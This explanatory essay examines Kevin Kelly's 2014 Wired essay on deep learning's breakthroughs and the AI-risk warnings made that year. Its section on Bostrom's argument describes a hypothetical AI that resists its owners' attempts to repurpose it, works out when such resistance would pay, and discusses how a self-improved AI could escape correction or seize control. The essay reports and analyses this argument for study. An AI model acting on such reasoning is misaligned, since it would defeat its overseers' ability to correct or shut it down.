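# Wired's Optimistic Coverage of Deep Learning in 2014 and the Warnings of the Same Year

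## Wired, Kevin Kelly and deep learning before October 2014

In October 2014 the American technology magazine Wired published "The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World", an essay by Kevin Kelly, one of its co-founders. Kelly credited the revival of artificial intelligence (AI) to cheap parallel computing, large collections of data and better algorithms. In the same year the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that AI could end humanity. In the two years before the essay, deep learning, a technique that most AI researchers had dismissed, had begun to win contests, and the largest internet companies had started hiring the few people who understood it.

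### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units, and training it on examples adjusts the strengths of the connections. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers of units.

Suppose a neural network has to tell whether a photograph shows a face. The photograph goes in as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A unit in the first layer multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection (its "weight"), adds up the results and passes the total on if it is above zero. A unit with a weight of +1 on one pixel and −1 on the pixel next to it is a crude edge detector. If the first pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the unit outputs 0.8, and if the two are equally bright, it outputs zero.

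Units in the second layer take their input from the edge detectors, so they can respond to edges in a certain arrangement, such as a corner or a ring. Units further up respond to combinations of those, such as an eye, a nose or a mouth. A unit at the top gives a high number when the right parts appear together. Gary Stix uses faces to explain the idea in Scientific American's *Deep Learning Is the A.I. Breakthrough We've Been Waiting For*. Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto researcher at the centre of the revival, used a bird when he explained it to Parloff (2016), in *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life*. In his example, the network detects edges first, then the angle of a beak and the circle of a head, then the two side by side.

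Nobody writes these detectors by hand. The weights start out more or less random, and the first answers are worthless. People supply photographs with the correct labels, and a procedure called backpropagation measures the gap between the network's output and the label, then adjusts the weights layer by layer from the top back down to the bottom. One connection is enough to show the arithmetic. An "eye" unit sends 0.5 along a connection of weight 0.6 to the "face" unit, whose output is therefore 0.3. The photograph does show a face, so the output should have been 1, and the squared error is 0.7² = 0.49. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is −2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.7, which means that a higher weight would give a smaller error. The program moves the weight against the slope by a small step, here a tenth of it, from 0.6 to 0.67. The output rises to 0.335 and the squared error falls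 to about 0.44. In general the rule is

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where w is a weight, E the error and η the size of the step. The program applies it to every weight in the network, for a very large number of photographs. The real test comes afterwards, on photographs that played no part in the training, because a network that had only stored its examples would be no use on a new face.

The description of layers progressing neatly from edges to faces is partly a teaching device. In June 2012 a Google team under Andrew Ng published an experiment in which a network spread over 1,000 computers processed 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube. In the highest layer, the team found one unit that responded strongly to cats and another that responded strongly to human faces. But Ng told Parloff that they found none for cars, and that they could not describe many of the units with any English word.

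### Why neural networks were out of favour

An AI winter is a period when disappointed expectations reduce interest in AI and funding for it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell links the first one to two very negative 1973 government reports on the field's prospects, one British and one American. The British report, by James Lighthill, concluded that no part of the field had had "the major impact that was then promised", which *NLP Meets the World* (2025) quotes in warning about an AI bubble. Funding returned in the early 1980s, largely for expert systems, which apply rules that human specialists have helped to write. People who remembered the 1970s were nervous. A 1984 conference panel in Austin, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), discussed "deep unease" that expectations had risen too high and that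 disaster would follow.

A second winter did follow, though accounts of it differ. Mitchell stresses that expert systems were brittle and often failed in unfamiliar situations. *NLP Meets the World* summarises a history by the computer scientist James Hendler, which partly blames researchers, who "disowned" expert systems that were doing well in industry and turned to problems where they had less to show.

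Interest in neural networks rose and fell over the decades, only partly in step with interest in AI as a whole. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple images. The New York Times reported that the Navy, which had paid for it, expected a computer that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The perceptron had a single layer of adjustable weights, and Rosenblatt's method could not train more than one. In 1969 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued in a book-length critique that extra layers would not help much anyway. According to MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015), the book killed interest in neural networks "at a stroke".

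Backpropagation revived neural networks in 1986, when Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that it could train several layers. Yann LeCun, a French researcher who had worked with Hinton, built a network at Bell Labs that read the handwriting on bank cheques. But the method was hard to apply to other problems, and rival techniques did better on the computers of the 1990s. By the middle of the decade, neural networks were back on the fringe.

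Many researchers also had a theoretical objection. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, and they expected it to get stuck where no small step helped but the error was still far above the minimum. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who with Hinton and LeCun kept the approach alive, wrote in *Springtime for AI*, published in Scientific American in 2016, that in a large enough network the error at most of these sticking points is close to the minimum. Researchers had established that only about a year before, well after the networks had started winning. In the lean years Bengio found it difficult to publish on the subject or to persuade graduate students to take it up. As late as early 2012, LeCun wrote a furious letter to a leading conference whose reviewers had turned down a paper reporting a record result.

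### The ImageNet contest of 2012

A public contest produced the result that changed minds. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers had sorted by what they showed. A yearly competition using part of the collection began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the rules in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Teams train their programs on labelled photographs from 1,000 categories, then run them on new photographs whose labels the organisers withhold. A program usually gets five guesses for each photograph and is marked wrong only if none is right. In the first two years the best scores improved only a little.

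In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a deep network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. Krizhevsky had trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on one computer with two graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia had designed these chips for video games, and they do many simple calculations at once. The network's error rate was 16.4 percent with the contest's own training data and 15.3 percent with extra data. The runner-up's was about 26 percent.

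Later accounts exaggerate this somewhat. Parloff wrote that the software had "almost twice the accuracy" of its nearest competitor, which is wrong, since accuracy rose from about 74 percent to about 85. The error rate fell by roughly two fifths. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, slightly overstates this drop as "almost halving". It was still an enormous jump for a contest in which progress had nearly stopped.

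Little in the winning design was new. Bengio and his co-authors call it basically the kind of network that LeCun had been developing for years, with a few additions that sped up learning or kept the network from fitting its examples too closely. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, the historian Hansen Hsu (2025) points to a forerunner called DanNet, which a Swiss laboratory had trained on GPUs and which won four image-recognition contests in 2011, on smaller collections of pictures. Speech researchers had accepted deep learning even earlier. After Hinton's visit in 2009, Microsoft's group saw improvements of more than 30 percent with its first prototypes. AlexNet added a victory on a test that the whole field of computer vision took seriously.

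Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence in October 2012, and accounts of its reception differ. Hsu writes that the veterans in the audience were unconvinced, but LeCun, who was there, remembers that many senior people "just flipped". Any doubters soon changed their minds, and Hsu reports that almost none of the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, while almost all of them did afterwards.

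### The companies move in

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up a company, DNNresearch, in 2012. Google bought it in March 2013. The University of Toronto reported in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) that the two students would move to Google, while Hinton would divide his time between the company and the university. On 9 December 2013 Facebook named LeCun as head of a new AI laboratory. The news agency AFP, in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013), said the lab was meant to use the social network's enormous store of data. In his own, loftier announcement, LeCun wrote of "major advances in Artificial Intelligence" (reprinted in Drobnis, 2013, *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*). Like Hinton, he kept a part-time post at his university. Baidu, the Chinese search company, hired Ng.

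The most striking purchase was DeepMind, a London company with about 50 employees and no commercial product. Google confirmed the deal on 27 January 2014 but would not give the price. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports of $400 million to $500 million. The Oxford Martin School gave £400 million (well over $600 million at the time), and Stix later wrote $617 million. Even the lowest figure is about $8 million per employee.

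DeepMind's main public evidence of progress was a paper on a program that had learned to play seven Atari video games without anyone telling it how each game worked. Kopytoff (2014) reported in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* that Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook all had large AI efforts of their own, and that analysts could not tell whether any of this would raise Google's profits. Google's decision to set up an AI ethics board became public at the same time as its purchase of DeepMind.

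Wired covered the first of these deals in March 2013, under the headline "Google Hires Brains that Helped Supercharge Machine Learning". The article quoted Ed Lazowska, a computer science professor at the University of Washington, who said that deep learning had already "revolutionized" the understanding and translation of language (UW CSE, 2013). More than two years later, MIT Technology Review treated deep learning's value for speech and images as settled but still called it "just a guess" that the technique would master language.

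### Wired and its editors

Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe launched Wired in 1993, and Kelly was its first executive editor. The magazine had a reputation for techno-optimism, the view that technological progress is the main thing that improves human life and that people should welcome it. David Karpf, an academic who has read much of the archive, described its successive editors in a newsletter essay in March 2026. Under Rossetto, who ran it until 1997, the magazine presented entrepreneurs as heroes and government officials, taxes and the older press as villains. Katrina Heron edited it through the dotcom boom, when issues ran to 300 or 400 pages, half of them advertisements. Chris Anderson, editor from 2001 to 2012, dropped much of the politics and the flattering profiles of business leaders but still believed in Silicon Valley, which the magazine covered, in Karpf's words, "like it was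 the future".

Karpf openly criticizes this outlook, writing that techno-optimism "has aged like raw milk". People who miss the old Wired describe it in much the same way, which is a reason not to discount his labels as an opponent's. He was answering two of them, the technology investors Trae Stephens and Garry Tan, and he agrees with Tan that the magazine has moved a long way from its optimistic beginnings, but not that this was a loss. The complaint is nearly as old as the magazine. In 1994 The Baffler, a journal of cultural criticism, called Wired "an aggressive apologist for the new Information capitalism".

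That line comes from the Tow Center's *Optimism or Boosterism?*, a history of technology coverage that also describes Kelly's role. It draws on Fred Turner, a communications professor and former journalist who wrote a book about the circle around Stewart Brand, the creator of the Whole Earth Catalog. Kelly belonged to that circle. According to Turner, he wanted Wired to be a forum for the networks of people he moved among, and thought of himself as "a convener of interesting ideas", much like the host of a discussion on The WELL, an early online community. He saw his job as starting conversations and printing them, and he often let the usual professional boundaries of journalism dissolve. An editor who sees the job that way looks for ideas that will get people talking, and Turner does not suggest that Kelly thought he also had to weigh them against the best opposing case.

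By 2014 Kelly had long since stepped down as executive editor, and Scott Dadich was editor-in-chief. Karpf, who dates Dadich's tenure from 2013 to 2016, finds those years harder to characterise than earlier ones. The technology companies had become giants, and the public backlash against them had not yet begun. The magazine made some attempts to take politics and social questions seriously. Karpf has the impression that most of them did not succeed, but he still teaches a few of the articles from that period to his students.

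## Kelly's article: the three breakthroughs and the forecasts

The quotations here come from three commentaries that reprint parts of Kelly's essay. One of them, History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleased AI on the World*, dates the essay to 27 October 2014. The longest extracts are on the blog of Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who agrees with Kelly that AI is a tool, as electricity and cars were. The third commentary is a newspaper column by David Brooks, who found something to worry about in the essay.

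### A utility like electricity

Kelly expected AI to be "cheap, reliable, industrial-grade digital smartness running behind everything". People would buy as much of it as they needed and notice it only when it failed. Like all utilities, it would be "supremely boring", even as it transformed the economy. He rejected two familiar pictures of AI, the "potentially homicidal" computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and a "rapture of superintelligence" (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest).

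Kelly also based his business forecast on the comparison with electricity. Once a town had electric current, an inventor could take a hand pump or a washtub and add a motor. "Everything that we formerly electrified we will now cognitize," Kelly wrote. He therefore thought the plans of the next 10,000 start-ups were easy to predict: "Take X and add AI."

Kelly thought people wanted "artificial smartness" from machines rather than intelligence. He described smartness as "focused, measurable, specific", while human intelligence comes with self-awareness, which he considered a handicap in a machine with a job to do. In his example, a self-driving car should watch the road rather than brood over an argument with the garage. He thought engineers might even have to prevent consciousness in AIs, and he predicted that companies would advertise their best services as "consciousness-free".

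Kelly thought the main virtue of these machines would be that they think differently from people. His example was Watson, the IBM system that had won the Jeopardy! quiz show. IBM researchers gave it recipes, nutritional data and research on flavour, and chefs at a festival in Austin cooked the dishes it proposed. Kelly tried a Swiss-Thai asparagus quiche and liked it.

All this depends on a guess that customers will want focused tools and companies will sell only those, so that HAL never gets built. Kelly gave reasons why a sensible buyer would prefer a focused tool, but not why nobody would build anything else.

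### Cheap parallel computation

Kelly explained the first breakthrough by analogy with the brain. He wrote that thinking is "an inherently parallel process", because billions of neurons fire at once, and that a neural network also "requires many different processes to take place simultaneously". A neural network doesn't strictly require this, since an ordinary processor can work through the units one after another and get the same answer more slowly.

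GPUs suit neural networks because they can do thousands of simple calculations at once. A layer of 1,000 units that each receive 1,000 numbers requires a million multiplications. No unit needs the result of another in its layer, so many of these multiplications can be done at the same time, which is much faster. Working out the colours of all the pixels in a video game is a similar job.

Two years before AlexNet, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) showed how much GPU speed mattered. The group trained networks of two to nine hidden layers on a GPU that ran the main training steps 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Their best network had about 12 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train. At a fortieth of the speed, it would have taken about six months, longer than most researchers would risk on an experiment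 that might fail. The network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, a record, even though the group had used plain backpropagation, a method then more than 20 years old. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

### Big data

"Every intelligence has to be taught," Kelly wrote. A person needs perhaps a dozen examples to tell cats from dogs, but a machine needs far more. This is because a network with millions of weights can fit a small set of photographs in a huge number of ways, and many of these rely on coincidences in the set. If every dog in the set stands on grass, the network can get a perfect score by detecting green. A photograph of a dog on a sofa makes that shortcut fail, and training moves the weights away from it. With enough varied examples, most of the patterns that still work also hold for new photographs. AlexNet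 had 60 million weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the original paper, reports that the network was trained on 1.2 million images.

Variety in training data matters as well as quantity, and computing power can supply some of that variety. Cireşan and colleagues had only 60,000 training digits, but their program rotated, stretched and warped them differently for each round of training, so the network rarely received the same image twice.

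### Better algorithms

Kelly credited the third breakthrough to Hinton, who in 2006 "made a key tweak" to the training of layered networks. The tweak addressed the tendency of backpropagation's error signal to shrink as it passes down from the top layer. If each layer passes on a quarter of what it receives, about one part in 65,000 is left after eight layers, and the bottom layers hardly learn.

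Hinton trained the layers one at a time, from the bottom up and without labels. The first layer learned to pick up regularities in the raw images, the second learned from the first layer's output, and so on up the stack. Researchers call this stage pre-training. Backpropagation then used labels to adjust the whole network from a sensible starting point instead of a random one.

The systems that won over the field in 2012 did not need pre-training. AlexNet learned from labelled photographs from the start. Cireşan and colleagues had already trained a network without pre-training, and its error rate of 0.35 percent beat the 0.39 percent of the best pre-trained network. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Hinton gave three reasons why earlier networks had disappointed: slow computers, too little labelled data and no good way to set the initial weights. Pre-training addressed the third,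 but with faster chips and more labelled pictures, researchers could often manage without it. Kelly was right about the hardware and the data, but AlexNet won the 2012 contest without the algorithm he singled out.

### Dividing the credit since then

All three of Kelly's factors have kept growing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. These growth rates don't show how much of the improvement in AI each factor caused.

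Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the shares for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted an equation of this form:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β₁ log C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and C is the computing used to train it. The period term captures improvements shared across the field, and the developer term captures a company's own know-how. Ten times as much computing adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, which raises a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. Over the period, the computing used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold, which adds about 2.9. Shared improvements in method had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing, which adds about 0.7. At the frontier, Mertens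 and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to computing.

This equation has no separate term for Kelly's "big data", but a good part of what the three researchers call computing reflects the amount of data. They calculated C by multiplying the number of weights by the amount of training text and by six, so doubling the text doubles C.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the two. They took a publicly known model design and a public text collection for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of design and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Changing from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computing would have. Changing the design was equivalent to only a 3.7-fold increase. They warn against concluding that design hardly mattered,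 because many design changes keep very large training runs from breaking down, and their models were too small to benefit. Small models may also gain more than large ones from carefully chosen text.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all those tested had raised it by less than a factor of ten together. The exception was the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word after another, to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, whose advantage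 grew with the amount of computing. Extrapolating to the amounts of computing used in 2023, they estimated that this change raised efficiency by a factor of 352, out of a total of 3,360.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that that extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude and rests on one paper. The essay estimates the combined progress in algorithms and data at about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times, and says better data probably accounts for most of it.

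The split between computing and algorithms looks more even when progress is measured by working time saved. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which reports experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, attributes 56 percent of the time saved by newer models to computing and 44 percent to algorithmic progress. But the second figure is the remainder after computing's share is subtracted, so it also includes gains from people getting better at using the models.

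Kelly's list has held up well, but no single set of percentages can probably show how much each breakthrough contributed, because they depend on one another. A design whose advantages appear only at large scale needs the computing power, and the computing power is of little use without text to train on.

### Narrow specialists

Kelly predicted that within ten years "99 percent of the artificial intelligence that you will interact with" would be narrow AI, built for one kind of task. For example, one program would translate any language but "do little else", and another would drive a car "but not converse".

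The ten years ended in October 2024. By then the AI that people deliberately used was typically a general-purpose language model, which could translate, converse and write software with the same set of weights. Kelly's 99 percent figure might still be technically right, though nobody has counted. He included AI that people meet "indirectly", and spam filters, film recommendations and photo sorters are still specialists that a person may encounter dozens of times a day. But he assumed that machines would become capable one task at a time, and so missed the main development, which was that a network trained on enough text could do many things, including translation.

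There is also some tension with another of his forecasts, that AI would come from a few "large, general-purpose" systems in the cloud. Perhaps he imagined specialised products built on those general systems. Many current AI products fit that description, since they have their own names and purposes but run on the same few models.

### An oligarchy of two or three

Kelly argued that more users bring a company more data, more data makes its AI smarter, and a smarter AI attracts more users. A company in this "virtuous cycle" grows until it "overwhelms any upstart competitors". He therefore thought the future would probably belong to "an oligarchy of two or three" commercial intelligences.

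Brooks took up this passage in a New York Times column, which Business Standard reprinted as *Our machine masters* in November 2014. He argued that power on the internet was already concentrating, as the ten largest websites' share of American page views had risen from 31 percent in 2001 to 75 percent in 2010. He wrote that AI would give engineers at a few giant companies "vast-though-hidden power" to decide how data are collected and to steer people's choices. In his view, anyone who expected them to use it only for good had "not read enough history". He also worried that people who follow a machine's prompts would grow more alike. Wladawsky-Berger quoted much more of Kelly's essay but omitted the passage about oligarchy.

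Kelly's number was close at the very top of the market. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the company that owns them. But open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, are not far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each open model, he found its score on a common index and the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

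Other measurements agree fairly well. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on 1 September were closed and the next four were open. The gap used to be much wider. On a composite of four tests in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Chinese companies now supply most of the strong open models. They made eight of the nine that *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) picks out from the period between January 2025 and July 2026.

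These comparisons cover only released models, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Even so, upstarts did much better than Kelly expected. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed when he wrote, and both overtook companies with far more users and data. The barrier to entry is high, but it seems to be mainly the cost of computing. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to computing power. Brooks's worry about concentrated power still applies, since only a handful of organisations can afford to develop a frontier model, but it is weaker where people can download a model three or four months behind the best and run it themselves.

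### Human-machine teams

After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess played by "centaurs", teams of people and computers. Wladawsky-Berger relates that Intagrand, a centaur made up of several people and several programs, won a 2014 tournament of this kind and was considered the best chess player, human or computer. Kelly added that unaided players had improved too. There were more than twice as many grandmasters as in 1997, and Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human, had trained with AI. Kelly argued that if AI could make people better at chess, "it stands to reason" that it could make them better pilots, doctors, judges and teachers.

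He was making two claims at once, that people with machines outperform either alone and that people learn from machines. Later experiments bear mostly on the first. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. For each of 370 results they compared the team with whichever did better alone, and expressed the difference as Hedges' g:

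g ≈ (team's average − average of the better one alone) / standard deviation

The average was −0.23. The teams did worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

This can happen when a doctor overrules a more accurate AI. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the doctor 80 percent. If the doctor is wrong more often than right when overruling the AI, the pair might end up at 85 percent. The doctor has improved, as Kelly said, but the patient would have been better off with the AI alone. MIT Sloan (2024), where two of the three authors work, reports that teams were most likely to gain in creating content and where people already outperformed the AI. They often fell short when the task was to make a decision, which is mostly what Kelly's doctors and judges do.

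Centaur chess players had years to learn when to trust the program. Participants in many of these experiments lacked that practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that typical experiments give people little chance to learn how to work with an AI and adjust their strategy. The average of −0.23 is therefore good evidence against expecting a gain from simply pairing a person with an AI, but weaker evidence about what experienced teams can do.

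### Watson in medicine

Kelly imagines Watson in a hospital as well as a kitchen. He writes that the "synthetic Dr. Watson" would be "maniacal" about its work and never wonder whether it should have studied English. IBM was already trying to build something similar, and in October 2013 it had announced an adviser for cancer doctors with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The hospital shelved the project in late 2016 after spending more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that auditors found the hospital had also skirted the university system's purchasing rules.

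A separate product, Watson for Oncology, reached hospitals in several countries. In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to the documents, this happened because engineers and doctors had trained the system on a few hypothetical cases and the opinions of a few specialists instead of data from real patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*). Morris (2018) reports in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that the complaints were two years old by then and that no patients had been harmed.

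Hospitals also compared Watson's advice with the decisions of their own cancer teams. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 26 such studies, in which agreement ranged from 23.2 to 95.83 percent. Agreement tended to be lower for older patients, for advanced cancers and in places where the recommended drugs were hard to get. Even the high figures need careful reading, because agreeing with the doctors does not prove that a treatment was right. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, also counted a case as agreement if Watson had listed the doctors' choice only "for consideration".

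In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics assets of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. In *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, Ridley cites a reported price of more than $1 billion and notes that IBM kept the core Watson technology.

Watson was an odd example of Kelly's three breakthroughs. The systematic review describes the cancer product as a knowledge base that experts curated, with only limited machine learning. It was therefore closer to the expert systems of the 1980s than to AlexNet, and it had very few real patients to learn from.

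## The warnings of 2014 and Kelly's reply

Kelly expected AI to arrive as a dull utility and thought HAL 9000 was the wrong thing to picture. The most careful warning of 2014 did not depend on a murderous computer either. In *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine with no ill will could destroy humanity by pursuing its goal very well.

### Bostrom's argument

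The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, summarised the argument on 18 November 2014 in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*. The argument starts from the idea that intelligence, meaning skill at achieving goals, can vary independently of the goals themselves. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. For example, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and aim only to calculate as many digits of pi as possible.

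Some aims help with almost any final goal, and Bostrom calls these convergent instrumental goals. The pi machine can calculate more digits if it gets more computers or improves its own design. It also has a reason to protect its goal. If its owners turn it into a machine that designs bridges, it will stop calculating digits, so the change is a disaster by the standard of its present goal. In Bostrom's words, an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals "if it still has those goals in the future". MIRI allows an exception for a machine that trusts people to change it better than it could change itself, but does not expect a superhuman AI to have that trust.

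The pi machine gains by resisting its owners only if its chance of success is high enough, and self-improvement raises that chance. Suppose the machine will calculate 1 trillion digits before its owners repurpose it, 100 trillion if it stops them, and none if it tries and fails. With a 0.5 percent chance of success, resisting yields half a trillion digits on average, so the machine does better to cooperate. A 50 percent chance raises the average to 50 trillion, which makes resisting the better choice. A machine that had improved itself enough could therefore escape correction, even if its owners had corrected weaker versions without trouble.

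The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that stories of this kind give machines "a parochial alpha-male psychology". MIRI answered that the argument doesn't assume an urge to dominate, because seizing control would help a superhuman AI achieve nearly any goal. A more doubtful assumption is that an AI will have one lasting goal and pursue it without limit. The pi machine has such a goal by assumption, but training a neural network on examples might produce something much less single-minded.

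### Musk and Hawking

Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter on 2 August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, three days before the date that History of Information gives for Kelly's essay, he took questions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", and compared its developers to a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon he summons. He said HAL 9000 would be "like a puppy dog" next to the AI he had in mind. Kelly also rejected HAL as a model for AI, but for the opposite reason.

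Musk also made a practical proposal, which tended to get less attention than his talk of demons. He was "increasingly inclined" to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, to make sure that "we don't do something very foolish". He was not asking people to stop building AI. He had invested in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build an artificial brain, and said he wanted to keep an eye on the field.

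Hawking gave his best-known warning on 2 December, when the BBC asked him about a new version of the system he used to speak, which included a basic form of AI. He said the primitive AI developed so far had been very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quotes Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected full AI within a few decades and thought people would stay in charge of it for "a decently long time". Carpenter admitted nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than people would help, ignore or destroy them.

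Neither Musk nor Hawking gave much of an argument for his conclusion. Their fame brought Bostrom's question to far more people than his book could have reached, but many responded to their slogans instead of the book.

### The exchange on Edge

By June the American broadcaster CNBC was reporting on Musk's and Hawking's fears together. On 14 November the computer scientist Jaron Lanier responded to such reports in *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), published on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate one another's ideas. He called the fear of an AI takeover a distraction from more ordinary dangers, and imagined cheap, 3D-printed drones that hunt and kill people. Lanier thought it made no real difference whether teenagers, terrorists or a self-directed AI sent them out, because society would have to control the drones in any case.

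Lanier had other complaints about what he called the mythology of AI. Translation programs depend on fresh examples from millions of human translators who aren't paid for them, and presenting the program as an independent mind hides their contribution. Recommendation systems learn from choices that their own recommendations have already influenced, so nobody can tell how much they measure people's tastes and how much they manipulate them. These problems did not depend on any future breakthrough. His drone example is less convincing, because a capable AI might find ways around controls that would stop a teenager. MIRI compared Lanier's view to saying that humans rule the planet because of their muscles rather than their intelligence.

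Kelly wrote one of the responses and also posted it on his blog, The Technium, as *Why I Don’t Worry About a Super AI*. He counted Lanier among those who had "raised an alarm about AI", although Lanier had argued that the alarm was misdirected. Kelly argued that AI was not improving exponentially, that people would reprogram any AI whose performance displeased them, that an AI was unlikely to reprogram itself to lock people out, and that teaching machines ethics was an opportunity.

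MIRI denied that its case rested on exponential progress. It wrote that some parts of AI had advanced rapidly and others had not, and that most had no good measure of progress. In a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, the median answers gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. Bostrom and the person who wrote MIRI's reply expected it later than these medians.

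Kelly and his critics agreed that there were probably decades to go, but they disagreed about how much time safety work would need. Kelly thought slow progress would let people fix problems as they appeared. MIRI thought that making a superhuman AI safe might take several decades of preparation, and only a handful of researchers had begun.

### Is anything doubling?

Kelly based his first claim on research for a recent article about commercial AI. He had asked AI researchers whether performance was improving exponentially, and they could point only to exponential growth in inputs, such as processors and data. Error rates on tests of particular skills, such as speech recognition, were approaching zero. But such tests could never have shown sustained exponential growth, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. Kelly also pointed out that nobody had a "ruler" for intelligence. He was right,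 but without a way to measure intelligence, he could not know that it was growing slowly.

The research organisation METR has since developed a measure with no such upper limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes how it pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. For each agent METR fits a curve that can be written as

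p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, p the agent's chance of success and β a number for how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the agent's "50 percent time horizon". OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

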